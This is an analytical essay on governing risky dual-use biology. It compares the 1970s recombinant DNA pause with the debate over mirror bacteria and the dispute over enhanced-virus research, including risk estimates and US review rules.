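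Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their first argument depends on the danger eventually falling toward zero. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed. The argument also requires protective work to speed up as much as dangerous work. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while technology accelerates, and faster growth reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. They accept that steering research, such as by supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens, may well do more for safety than speeding or slowing all of it.

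In dual-use research, faster growth is a better answer to the danger of misuse than to the danger of a laboratory accident. Misuse is a risk of living with a technology, such as a widespread ability to make dangerous viruses, and people can reduce that risk by reaching a safer stage sooner. A laboratory accident is a risk of developing the technology. If an experiment has a 1% chance of releasing a virus, performing it ten years earlier leaves the chance at 1%. Only making the experiment safer or not performing it reduces the risk.

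In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and could easily be high. This is a strong argument against stopping technology in general, but it does not justify a particular experiment, because society could skip that experiment and keep growing.

### Where the positions part

Five questions divide precaution, pressing ahead and steering, and each affects a different part of these calculations.

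- **Can anyone foresee the harm?** Waiting has option value only if theory and small tests can reveal the danger before wide use does, which those who would press ahead doubt.
- **Is the risky work worth its benefit?** In the two-period example, raising the yearly benefit from 10 to 14 was enough to reverse the decision. For a real experiment, only the benefit that no safer method could provide should count.
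- **What does delay cost?** Clancy's estimate covers science as a whole, and the cost of holding back one technology could be far higher or lower. Fear of legal trouble can also slow work that nobody has banned. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patenting of implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.
- **Does restraint hold?** The models of adoption assume that a single government can control the technology. If another country goes ahead anyway, waiting gives up the benefit and may leave most of the danger.
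- **Can rules be aimed narrowly?** Clancy recommends treating faster science and lower risk as separate goals, with separate policies for each. If governments can stop a few dangerous experiments without slowing the rest of biology, they can avoid most of the trade-off in his model. If they can't, every gain in safety also costs some useful research.

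## Can the harm be foreseen? Recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria

Waiting before using a technology is worth more when people can learn about its dangers in the meantime. In the 1970s, biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. Since 2024, many biologists have argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known life. In both cases, biologists called for restraint before anyone had been harmed. They could test their fears about recombinant DNA in sealed laboratories with a weakened bacterium, but they can test only parts of the argument against mirror bacteria, because the decisive experiment would require creating them.

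### The pause of 1974

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg of Stanford University was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, called him to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread tumour genes among people. Berg could not rule this out, so he postponed the experiment. Two years later, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed a fairly easy way to move genes into bacteria, so many laboratories would soon be able to do similar work.

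In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, into bacteria. Berg and his colleagues acknowledged that they were judging potential risks without evidence of actual harm. The pause had no legal force, but researchers appear to have kept to it for the seven months it lasted.

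### Matching containment to risk

The pause ended in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, where about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met to decide how the work could safely resume. They ranked experiments by estimated risk and set precautions for each rank.

| Estimated risk | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The hazards are small and well understood | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
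| Low | The new DNA should not make the organism more harmful or harder to treat | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that could create airborne droplets |
| Moderate | There is a significant chance of making a harmful organism | Gloves, and separate rooms where air flows inward |
| High | The organism could seriously harm workers or the public | Airlocks, showers, changes of clothing and filtered exhaust air |

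The estimates were educated guesses. For example, the rules were stricter for DNA from mammals than for DNA from frogs, because mammalian DNA seemed more likely to contain viruses that could infect people. The participants also agreed to keep deferring a few experiments, such as those using genes from the most dangerous pathogens.

The biologist Sydney Brenner persuaded the meeting to add a second kind of protection, using bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory. Sealed rooms depend on people following the rules, but a weakened bacterium should die even if somebody spills it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) included both kinds of protection in the guidelines it issued in June 1976 for the researchers it funded. For some experiments, the guidelines required that no more than one in 100 million bacteria be able to survive outside the laboratory. A litre of dense culture can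 contain a trillion bacteria, so even this standard could leave 10,000 survivors after a spill. The weakened bacteria were therefore used in addition to sealed rooms.

Making such a bacterium was harder than Brenner and others had expected. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, spent more than a year developing a strain that bile would kill and that needed nutrients not found in the gut. Some experiments had to wait until the strain was ready.

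### Testing the fears

Most experiments used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories for decades, and scientists could test many of their fears about it directly. Volunteers in Britain swallowed ordinary K-12, which disappeared from their guts within about a week. In June 1977 about 50 specialists in infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review the evidence on whether added genes could make K-12 cause an epidemic. They concluded that this was practically impossible, partly because K-12 lacks many traits needed to cause disease, and earlier attempts to make the strain harmful had failed.

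Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues at NIH then tested something close to Berg's original experiment. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into weakened K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. Polyoma was a good choice because tiny amounts infect mice, which made the test very sensitive, and because it was not known to harm people. The team worked in a maximum-containment laboratory anyway. In results published in 1979, the bacteria did not infect the mice. Some preparations of purified DNA did infect them, but far less readily than the virus.

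The discovery in 1977 that most animal genes contain interruptions was also reassuring. Animal cells remove these interruptions before making a protein, but bacteria cannot, so a random piece of animal DNA would seldom produce a working protein in *E. coli*.

NIH relaxed its rules as this evidence came in. Revised guidelines that took effect in January 1979 exempted roughly a third of experiments, and by the early 1980s most work needed only ordinary laboratory precautions. The tests had not proved every use of recombinant DNA safe. Susan Wright, a historian of science, has argued that the Falmouth specialists answered a narrow question about epidemics caused by K-12, while officials and scientists treated their answer as reassurance about the whole field. It was less informative about whether laboratory workers might fall ill, for instance, or about experiments with other bacteria.

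### False alarm or cheap insurance?

Scientists later learned that much of the fear was mistaken. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter and came to regret it. But in 1974 nobody had done the experiments that would have justified his later confidence. A precaution can be sensible even if the feared harm never occurs, provided that the burden it imposes is small.

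The precautions did fairly little harm. Scientists working for Genentech made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, only four years after the letter, and American regulators approved it in 1982. Diabetics could use animal insulin in the meantime. The rules did hinder some laboratories. A rival team from Harvard wanted to use DNA from human cells, for which the guidelines required maximum containment, so in 1978 its members travelled to a military laboratory in England, where they failed. Genentech's scientists had built their insulin gene chemically, so they faced much lighter restrictions. The rules therefore affected which method succeeded as well as how quickly.

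The precautions also helped scientists avoid legislation. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and researchers lobbied against them, citing the Falmouth conclusions. None passed. By 1977, then, the scientists had a strong interest in describing the danger as small. This doesn't show that they were insincere in 1974, when their letter attracted public attention they could have avoided.

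Critics had a better complaint about who made the decisions. Senator Edward Kennedy objected in 1975 that scientists had been making public policy in private. The Asilomar organisers invited journalists and a few lawyers but hardly anyone to represent laboratory workers or nearby residents. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some experiments at Harvard and MIT while a board of local citizens studied the risks. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work continue with extra safeguards, and the council passed an ordinance allowing this. According to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), the ordinance gave companies stability, and the biotechnology firm Biogen chose Cambridge for a pilot plant because of the city's rules. Biogen had other reasons to go there, since two of its founders worked at Harvard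 and MIT. Still, the episode is evidence that a public inquiry can reach a moderate decision without driving research away.

The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme to develop such weapons using the new genetics, in violation of the treaty it had just signed. Asilomar's sealed rooms and weakened bacteria guarded against accidents but would not have stopped a government that wanted to cause harm. The success of the guidelines is therefore evidence about controlling accidents, but not about preventing misuse.

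### Why a mirror cell might escape attack

The American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria* (2025) compares molecular handedness to human hands, which are mirror images but do not line up when one is placed on top of the other with both palms up. Many molecules also come in left-handed and right-handed versions, a property called chirality. The two versions contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but living things can react to them very differently. For example, one version of carvone smells of spearmint and the other of caraway.

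Life on Earth almost always uses left-handed amino acids to make proteins and right-handed sugars to make DNA and RNA. Chemists can make mirror versions of many of these molecules. Enzymes that break down ordinary proteins cannot bind mirror proteins properly, so a mirror drug can stay in the body longer, and the immune system may hardly react to it. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that the concern is a complete mirror organism that could reproduce, not these molecules.

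The properties that make a mirror drug useful could make a mirror bacterium dangerous:

1. **Detection.** Immune cells recognise many bacteria by the shapes of molecules on their surfaces. Mirror molecules have the wrong shape for many of these receptors, so the body might not notice the infection in time.
2. **Antibodies.** To produce a strong antibody response, immune cells usually have to cut up the invader's proteins and display the pieces. Mirror proteins resist cutting, which would probably weaken the response.
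3. **Predators.** Viruses called phages kill ordinary bacteria by taking over their machinery to make copies of themselves. That machinery could not read a natural phage's genes if it were built the other way round. Single-celled predators might swallow mirror bacteria but be unable to digest them properly.

Most antibiotics also depend on handedness, but a few do not. WHO thinks scientists could develop new drugs and vaccines, although making enough of them quickly would be very difficult. Protecting every vulnerable animal and plant would probably be impossible.

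A mirror bacterium would also have a serious weakness, because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. It would have to live mainly on simple nutrients that have no handedness, or use ordinary food inefficiently. Whether it could spread depends on whether escaping its enemies would help it more than poor food would hurt it.

Defenders of recombinant DNA could argue that bacteria have been exchanging genes for billions of years and that gut bacteria are exposed to human DNA all the time, but no one has ever found a mirror organism. According to WHO, ordinary life could not evolve into one, because evolution works in small steps and the change would require reversing a huge number of molecules at once. The long survival of life is therefore no evidence that it could withstand mirror bacteria.

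### The warning of December 2024

Scientists had discussed the idea informally for decades, but nobody thoroughly assessed the risks until December 2024, when 38 researchers published an article in *Science* with a technical report of about 300 pages. In *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, McCarty and Moorhouse recount the report's warning that mirror organisms could spread around the world, fatally infect people and drive vulnerable species to extinction. The 38 researchers concluded that "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers", nobody should create it.

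They applied this conclusion even to mirror bacteria with built-in weaknesses, the safeguard Asilomar had relied on. If that safeguard had failed in Asilomar's case, the escaped bacteria would have been a feeble laboratory strain facing all the usual enemies of bacteria, whereas escaped mirror bacteria might have very few. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) reports that some of the people who issued the warning had previously wanted to create mirror bacteria. Their change of mind makes the warning more credible, because they had something to lose by it.

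WHO sees few likely benefits from mirror bacteria. The main one would be producing mirror drugs, much as companies now use ordinary bacteria to make insulin. But chemists can already make mirror molecules without living cells, and WHO expects that better methods could supply enough for medicine.

If people can get the useful molecules in a safer way, delaying mirror bacteria harms few people. That makes it less surprising that an advocate of progress such as Jason Crawford supports restraint here.

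### How remote is the danger?

The biochemist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in Hangzhou makes mirror molecules, thinks the discussion is far ahead of the science. His group needed nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest reported by 2025. A bacterium contains hundreds or thousands of different components, many of which scientists have not fully described. Nobody has assembled even an ordinary living cell from its separate parts. Zhu considers a mirror organism well beyond present-day science and compares a moratorium on basic research to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity.

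Second, Zhu fears that restrictions meant for an organism that is still a long way off would hold back useful work on mirror molecules. Companies and universities are developing dozens of these molecules as possible drugs, including treatments for cancer and infectious disease. Mirror DNA could store information for a long time because ordinary organisms cannot easily break it down, and mirror enzymes might help digest plastic waste.

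The 2024 paper also supports continued research on mirror molecules, so the disagreement is about work that is useful now but might help someone create mirror bacteria. The hardest case is the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that makes proteins in cells. Zhu expects it to speed up drug discovery greatly. His laboratory has been working on a simplified version since 2016 and in 2025 was still years from finishing it. WHO reports that some scientists think nobody should ever build a mirror ribosome. If they are right, restraint would mean giving up much more useful research than a ban on mirror bacteria alone would.

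Zhu proposes waiting to regulate until a clear milestone, the first assembly of an ordinary living cell from its parts. A mirror cell would be much harder to make, so he thinks governments would still have time to pass rules afterwards, and would know more. This is a reasonable way to avoid regulating too early, but it works only if nobody can make a mirror cell without first passing that milestone, and if governments act quickly once someone passes it. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, doubt that adjusting the rules as the science advances would give much protection, because there are few reliable warning signs.

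WHO puts mirror life at least a decade away, and most experts similarly put it one to three decades away, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a debate held by a Geneva foundation. Cuéllar and colleagues think a determined effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might shorten the wait. A long wait makes the danger less urgent, but it also makes restraint easier, because few people have yet built careers or companies on the work that would be restricted. Collingridge's dilemma is unusually mild here, since scientists can describe a possible mechanism of harm while the technology is still easy to stop.

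### Could mirror bacteria spread in nature?

The most detailed challenge to the 2024 warning comes from ecology. In *Ecological constraints to mirror life*, Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues modelled a few mirror cells entering an established community of ordinary bacteria. The ordinary bacteria already eat the nutrients that both kinds can use, and their remains are mostly food of the wrong handedness for the mirror cells. The abstract concludes that widespread establishment is "highly unlikely".

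One of the models shows what this conclusion depends on. In a closed ecosystem where dead cells become food for living ones, a few mirror cells can multiply only if

(*δ*ₙ ÷ *δ*ₘ) × [*λ* + *g*(1 − *λ*)] > 1.

Here *δ*ₙ and *δ*ₘ are the death rates of natural and mirror bacteria, *λ* is the share of dead matter that turns into nutrients without handedness, and *g* is how well mirror cells use the remaining food compared with natural cells. (This version leaves out antibiotics that slow growth without killing.)

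If both kinds die at the same rate, the mirror cells lose whenever they feed less well, because the term in square brackets is then less than 1. In the illustrative case that Pla-Mauri and colleagues plot, *λ* is 0.1 and *g* is 0.5, so the term is 0.55. Mirror bacteria would then spread only if natural bacteria died at least 1.8 times as fast. That would happen if phages, predators and other enemies caused more than 45% of deaths among natural bacteria and the mirror cells escaped them all. If the mirror cells could not use food of the wrong handedness at all, that threshold would rise to 90%.

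Agashe, Binder and four colleagues, who had helped write the 2024 technical report, published a reply in July 2026, *Comment on "Ecological constraints to mirror life"*. They point out that many of the main models assume equal death rates for mirror and ordinary bacteria, and so leave out the advantage that worries them. Where the models include it, mirror bacteria can invade. Pla-Mauri and colleagues treat heavy predation as a special case, but Agashe and colleagues answer that enemies that depend on handedness often cause most bacterial deaths in surface waters, living soils and the bodies of animals. They add that infected animals could keep reintroducing mirror bacteria to places where the bacteria could not settle permanently.

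They also argue that the absence of mirror organisms in nature does not show that they would fail, because evolution may have had no way to produce them. They add that a rich variety of species does not guarantee protection, since foreign plants and animals regularly invade tropical ecosystems.

The reply is right about the mathematics, and the preprint's supplementary models also show that a mirror microbe can invade if its lower death rate outweighs its poorer growth. But that does not make invasion likely in any particular place, because nobody knows how well a real mirror cell would feed or how completely it would escape predators and phages. The two groups agree on the kind of calculation needed but disagree about the numbers. Researchers can measure one of those numbers, the share of bacterial deaths caused by predators and phages, without making a mirror cell.

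Mirror bacteria might be able to infect people even if they failed in soil or seawater. The body is warm and full of nutrients, so the immune response matters more there than competition for food. Zhu and others have suggested that this response might be stronger than predicted in 2024. The sugary coatings of natural bacteria vary more in handedness than proteins do, so the immune system might recognise parts of a mirror coating.

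### From a warning to a moratorium

Scientists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for a summit called the Spirit of Asilomar. Inf'OGM (2025), a French organisation critical of genetic engineering, complains that the participants failed to produce a joint statement. They published 27 "entreaties" instead, and the MIT Media Lab's *Kevin Esvelt and the Spirit of Asilomar* lists mirror life among the subjects covered. Each entreaty needed the support of at least 10% of those attending, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. About 300 people attended, so 30 signatures were enough, and we can't assume that most participants agreed with any given entreaty.

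Agreement on mirror life, however, seems to have been broad. Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*, a critic's account of the summit, complains that participants agreed about this distant threat but not about research that makes existing viruses more dangerous. One possible reason is that hardly anyone's current work depends on making a mirror bacterium. Consensus was harder where restraint would have stopped experiments people were already doing.

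Several official bodies have since supported restraint. Cuéllar and colleagues report that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently examined the 2024 analysis and supported its key findings. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has called for a moratorium on creating mirror organisms. Its work on synthetic biology starts from a duty to protect the biosphere for its own sake as well as for human use. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* recommends that countries agree on red lines well before a mirror organism becomes feasible.

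Some participants at a two-day National Academies workshop in September 2025 were more doubtful. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records participants' views without endorsing them. One participant said that significant evidence for judging the threat was missing, and another thought it was too early to identify ways to reduce the risk. Others wanted researchers to stop and review the evidence at unambiguous technical milestones. One possible milestone was a mirror ribosome, though some participants thought large obstacles would remain between a ribosome and a living cell.

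Money could influence both sides. Eleven people who co-wrote the *Science* article sit on the advisory committee of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the nonprofit that requested the workshop. GESDA notes that philanthropies concerned with existential risk have been associated with the recent campaign, while governments in the United States, China and Europe funded early research on mirror biology. Scientists like Zhu also have an interest in protecting their laboratories. These interests are a reason to check the arguments. The German committee's review is useful partly because it was independent.

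In July 2026, Kalra and colleagues published the most detailed prevention plan so far, for the research organisation RAND. They want the United States to commit publicly to never making mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is trying. They advise American officials to work openly with China, since secrecy could convince each country that the other was building a weapon. They treat drugs and other countermeasures as a limited backup. The United States would give up little by making this commitment if mirror bacteria are useless as weapons, as they would be if nobody could control them, but a government might think they could be useful.

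In the same month, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out policy responses. However, the new American policy on high-risk research does deny federal funds for creating mirror organisms.

The moratorium proposed in 2024 differs from the 1974 pause in how it could end. Berg and his colleagues asked for a delay until scientists could meet and agree on precautions, which took seven months. The 2024 proposal sets no end date and would lift the restriction only if strong evidence of safety appeared. The scientists who proposed it have not said exactly what evidence would be enough.

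### Testing without the organism

Some of that evidence could come from safe experiments. Participants at the National Academies workshop suggested testing how animals or laboratory-grown tissues respond to selected mirror molecules, and whether repeated exposure changes the response. A strong immune reaction would weaken one of the main reasons for concern. Like the tests of the 1970s, each of these experiments would examine a single step on the way to harm. But Martin and Rowe could also give mice the bacterium that people feared, while these experiments would use only mirror molecules.

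Indirect tests can give a reasonable person only limited reassurance. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that mirror bacteria would cause a global catastrophe, and that each reassuring result is three times as likely if the bacteria are harmless as if they are dangerous. One such result lowers the probability to about 8%, and four independent ones lower it to about 0.3%. But tests on isolated molecules may all share the same flaw, such as missing something about how a whole cell behaves, in which case the later results add much less. Even 0.3% would be a very high chance of catastrophe to accept for molecules that people can make in other ways.

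Creating a mirror bacterium in a sealed laboratory would answer more questions and would not in itself be a disaster. A colony in a sealed laboratory has not yet escaped, so Kalra and colleagues go rather far in warning that containment might become impossible with the first success. But containment would have to keep working. If 20 laboratories eventually kept such bacteria for 50 years, and each had a 0.1% chance of a release every year, the chance of at least one release would be about 63%. By contrast, a leak from recombinant DNA work in the 1970s would probably have released a bacterium that died within days.

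Scientists can begin work on detection without taking this risk. Researchers at the universities of Strathclyde and Durham have proposed adding fluorescent probes to a sample and measuring which way the emitted light twists, which could reveal mirror molecules. They have not yet tested the method but plan to begin with ordinary cells (Nield, 2026, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*). A detector could show inspectors whether someone had broken a moratorium, though it would not stop an outbreak.

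## Is dangerous research worth doing? The dispute over enhanced viruses

Scientists can give up mirror bacteria with little loss, because hardly anyone's work depends on them. Research that makes existing viruses more dangerous is harder to judge, since laboratories have done it for years and its defenders think it helps prevent pandemics. Virologists use the term "gain-of-function" for a wide range of experiments, many of which carry little risk. The dispute is about the few that could make a virus deadlier or better at spreading between people. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* cites an estimate by the virologist Michael Imperiale that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do such work.

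### The bird flu experiments

By early 2012, doctors had confirmed about 600 human infections with H5N1, a strain of avian influenza, and about 60% of those patients had died. Nearly all of those infected had caught the virus from birds. It rarely spread between people, and virologists disagreed about whether it could evolve to do so easily.

Two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, tested whether H5N1 bird flu could become able to spread through the air between mammals. They used ferrets, which catch and pass on influenza much as people do. Both teams found that a few genetic changes allowed a virus with H5N1's main surface protein to spread this way. None of the ferrets that caught it through the air died, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people.

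Fouchier, Kawaoka and other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in January 2012 while governments considered what to do. The US government's biosecurity advisers had first wanted to remove some details from the two papers, but after a second meeting they voted to publish both. Imperiale, one of the advisers, found the public health argument compelling but left the meeting exhausted and worried that something bad might happen. The pause lasted until January 2013. Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, reports that the US government issued new rules for work on H5N1 and other pathogens the following month.

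The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA led to experiments that tested the main fears directly. Nobody could do the same for H5N1, because testing directly whether the altered viruses would spread among people would mean exposing people to them. The year's delay gave officials time to write rules but could not settle how dangerous the viruses were.

### What the research is supposed to provide

Defenders claim that the research improves surveillance. If scientists know which genetic changes help a virus spread, health officials can look for those changes in birds and act before the virus reaches people. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and a leading critic of such experiments, doubts that the results are reliable enough for this. His example, described in Undark, is a drug-resistant influenza virus that spread around the world in the late 2000s. Virologists had already put one of its mutations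 into a common strain and found that it crippled the virus. As that strain evolved in nature, the same mutation became an advantage, so officials who had relied on the laboratory result would have ignored an important change. One example cannot show how often such predictions fail. Even a correct prediction helps only if someone samples the right animals in time, and few people were monitoring pigs closely before a pig virus started the 2009 pandemic.

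The evidence on vaccines is mixed. Kawaoka said his ferret experiments showed that countries should keep stockpiles of bird flu vaccine. But American regulators had licensed an H5N1 vaccine for the national stockpile in 2007, so the experiments could only strengthen the case for an existing policy. Other kinds of gain-of-function research have been more clearly useful. Manufacturers need vaccine viruses that grow well, so improving their growth is a routine part of making influenza vaccine. Virologists also adapted the SARS virus to mice so that they could test treatments. In 2017, researchers used mice infected with the adapted virus to study remdesivir, an antiviral that doctors later gave to COVID-19 patients. None of this work required making a virus spread better among people, so the strongest evidence of benefit comes from the less dangerous research.

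The last claimed benefit is basic knowledge. The ferret experiments gave good evidence that H5N1 could become airborne among mammals, which some virologists had doubted. The virologist Vincent Racaniello argued that nobody can tell scientists what to study, because nobody knows where the next good result will come from. His argument supports funding many kinds of research, but it applies equally to safe experiments, so it gives no reason to prefer a dangerous one.

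Lipsitch and Alison Galvani proposed safer methods in 2014, such as studying single viral proteins, comparing natural strains and developing vaccines that work against many kinds of influenza. Kawaoka replied that these could not replace his experiments. He was right that a test on one protein cannot show whether a whole virus will spread between animals. But governments could prepare for an H5N1 pandemic without knowing for certain whether the virus could spread this way, and they had already begun to.

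### From one infection to a pandemic

Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, published an estimate of the risk in 2014. They multiplied the chance of each step between a laboratory accident and a pandemic, and then the number of deaths:

1. **Infection.** American high-containment laboratories had reported four infections in at most 2,044 laboratory-years of work. That is about 0.2% per laboratory-year.
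2. **Spread.** Models of influenza outbreaks suggested that one infected worker would have a 5% to 60% chance of starting an epidemic that spread widely.
3. **Pandemic.** Multiplying these gives a chance of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year.
4. **Deaths.** If a pandemic infected a third of 7 billion people, it would kill about 23 million at a fatality rate of 1%, and 1.4 billion at a rate of 60%.
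5. **Expected deaths.** The result is about 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

The lower figure of 2,000 deaths a year is an average. Almost every year would have no deaths, but each would carry a very small chance of an enormous disaster.

The first step relies on only four infections, which by the usual statistical methods are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.5%. Lipsitch and Inglesby also tried records from a US government institute, which suggested about one infection per 100 full-time workers per year. From that rate, they calculated 10,000 to 10 million expected deaths for each worker-year.

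A single case of influenza may not start an epidemic, because many people with the virus infect nobody, while a few infect many others. In one simple model, the chance that one case starts a large epidemic is 1 − 1/*R*, where *R* is the average number of people each case infects. If *R* is 1.5, the chance is about 33%. It is lower if a few people do most of the spreading, and lower still if doctors isolate the first case quickly.

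Most of the 700-fold range in the result comes from the assumed fatality rate, which is 1% at the bottom and 60% at the top. The high estimate is doubtful because the 60% figure comes from patients with confirmed diagnoses, who were probably sicker than average, and because a virus might become less deadly as it adapted to spread between people. These objections apply much less to the low estimate, which already assumes a low fatality rate.

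According to the 2014 estimate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a combined chance of about 1% to 11% of starting a pandemic.

### Why Fouchier's estimate was so much lower

Fouchier answered Lipsitch and Inglesby in 2015, disagreeing with them at every step. He argued that his laboratory would start a pandemic less than once in about 33 billion years. At that rate, even if the pandemic killed 1.4 billion people, the expected toll would be about 0.04 deaths a year.

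| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| A worker becomes infected | 0.2% per laboratory-year, based on infections with all kinds of pathogen | Far less likely, because none of those infections involved a virus and his laboratory had extra protection |
| The infection spreads | 5% to 60% | Far less likely, because exposed staff would receive antiviral drugs and go into quarantine |
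| The virus kills many people | 1% to 60% of those infected | Uncertain, because the virus might not spread or kill among people |

The absence of viral infections is weak evidence that the risk is low. An event that has not happened in 2,044 laboratory-years could have a true rate as high as about 0.15% per laboratory per year, close to the rate Lipsitch and Inglesby used. Only some of those laboratories handled viruses, so the upper limit for them is higher. Elsewhere, researchers caught the SARS virus in laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. Nine people caught the virus in the Beijing outbreak, and the mother of one of the researchers died.

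Fouchier's extra protections are a much better argument. His staff worked with sealed equipment, wore respirators and received vaccines. But it is hard to judge how much these protections reduce the risk when combined. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a laboratory has five safeguards, and each stops 90% of the accidents that get past the others. If they fail independently, only one accident in 100,000 gets past all five. But if a single mistake disables all of them in 1% of accidents, about one accident in 100 gets through, a thousand times as many.

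In June 2014, dozens of workers at a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) laboratory may have been exposed to anthrax after colleagues wrongly believed they had killed the bacteria. People who think a sample is harmless don't wear respirators or report for treatment, so one mistake can defeat several safeguards. Soon afterwards, news broke that the CDC had accidentally shipped out a dangerous influenza virus.

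Fouchier reached his very low figure by multiplying several such reductions. If a single cause could make several precautions fail together, that figure would be far too optimistic. Lipsitch and Inglesby's average may still be too high for an exceptionally careful laboratory. If its precautions reduced the risk a hundredfold, the expected number of deaths would be 20 to 14,000 per laboratory-year.

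### What the official assessment could measure

The accidents of 2014 made the dispute public. On 1 July, workers found six vials of smallpox virus in an unsecured storage room at NIH. That month, Lipsitch helped organise a meeting of about 20 people, mostly academics, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some wanted a moratorium, but others thought that went too far, and the group settled on asking for a rigorous assessment of risks and benefits. Hundreds of scientists signed the group's statement. Hundreds also signed a rival statement, published by Racaniello and others, that expressed confidence in existing safety standards.

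In October the Obama administration stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and certain coronaviruses while it assessed the risks and benefits. NIH hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, whose final report in 2016 ran to more than 1,000 pages.

Gryphon could estimate relative risk, or how much worse an accident with an altered virus would probably be than one with the natural strain. Greater transmissibility, for example, could greatly increase the expected harm, while some other changes would add little. Gryphon could not reliably estimate absolute risk, because there were too few data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes and how often those mistakes lead to infections. It described the benefits but did not quantify most of them.

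To judge whether an experiment is worthwhile, a funder needs to know the absolute risk as well as the relative risk. If altering a virus makes an accident ten times as harmful, the expected toll might rise from one death in a thousand years to one in a hundred years, or from 1,000 deaths a year to 10,000.

A rough calculation shows how large the benefits would have to be. Suppose a natural influenza pandemic has a 2% chance of starting each year and kills 10 million people on average. The expected toll is then 200,000 deaths a year. A laboratory with an expected toll of 2,000 deaths a year would offset them if each year of its work prevented 1% of natural pandemic deaths for one year, or 0.1% for ten years. If the laboratory's expected toll were 20 deaths a year, a 0.001% reduction for ten years would be enough. If it were 1.4 million, each year of work would have to prevent every natural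 pandemic death for seven years. Nobody has measured how many deaths this kind of research prevents, so the calculation shows only what each side needs to establish.

Funders can still compare an experiment with safer ways of getting the same information. If a safer method provides nearly all the benefit, they don't need to know whether the dangerous method's risk is one in a thousand or one in a million. The size of the risk matters much more when no other method will do, but Gryphon's report could not establish it.

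### Review before the ban

The government lifted the funding pause in December 2017. Under the new rules, a committee at the US Department of Health and Human Services had to approve experiments expected to create or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Biosecurity experts Klotz and Koblentz thought the principles were reasonable but wanted a stronger review process.

According to Reason (2025), the committee reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged, while others it should have examined never reached it. The funding agencies that decided which experiments to refer had already chosen to support the research.

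The review could be extremely slow for scientists whose work did go to the committee. Undark interviewed one whose team had studied mutations in the virus that causes COVID-19 by adding them to a weakened version of the original strain. The mutations made the weakened virus cause worse illness in animals, but it still replicated less well than the original strain. The team applied to NIH in February 2022 and spent hundreds of hours preparing documents without a template. The committee rejected the proposal in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. Imperiale needed more information to judge whether the work was dangerous, but was sure the review had taken too long.

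The rules also affected safer work. Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins University, had to stop all of his laboratory's seasonal influenza research, although he was not proposing to create a new virus. At the University of Pittsburgh, biosafety officers brought police to confiscate weakened bird flu viruses from Seema Lakdawala's laboratory, and the FBI later called her. She says the university eventually acknowledged that the viruses weren't dangerous, while the university says it followed proper procedures. Lakdawala now avoids such experiments. These cases come from researchers with complaints, so they don't establish how common the problem was, but they do show that a rule can also do harm when researchers abandon work because they can't tell what it covers.

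The Biden administration published broader rules in May 2024. Lipsitch gave them an A minus because they were clearer and more specific, but he was disappointed that the public would not receive detailed information about risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). Funding agencies would still have decided which experiments needed the toughest review. NIH (2025) planned to apply the rules from 6 May 2025.

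### How COVID-19 changed the politics

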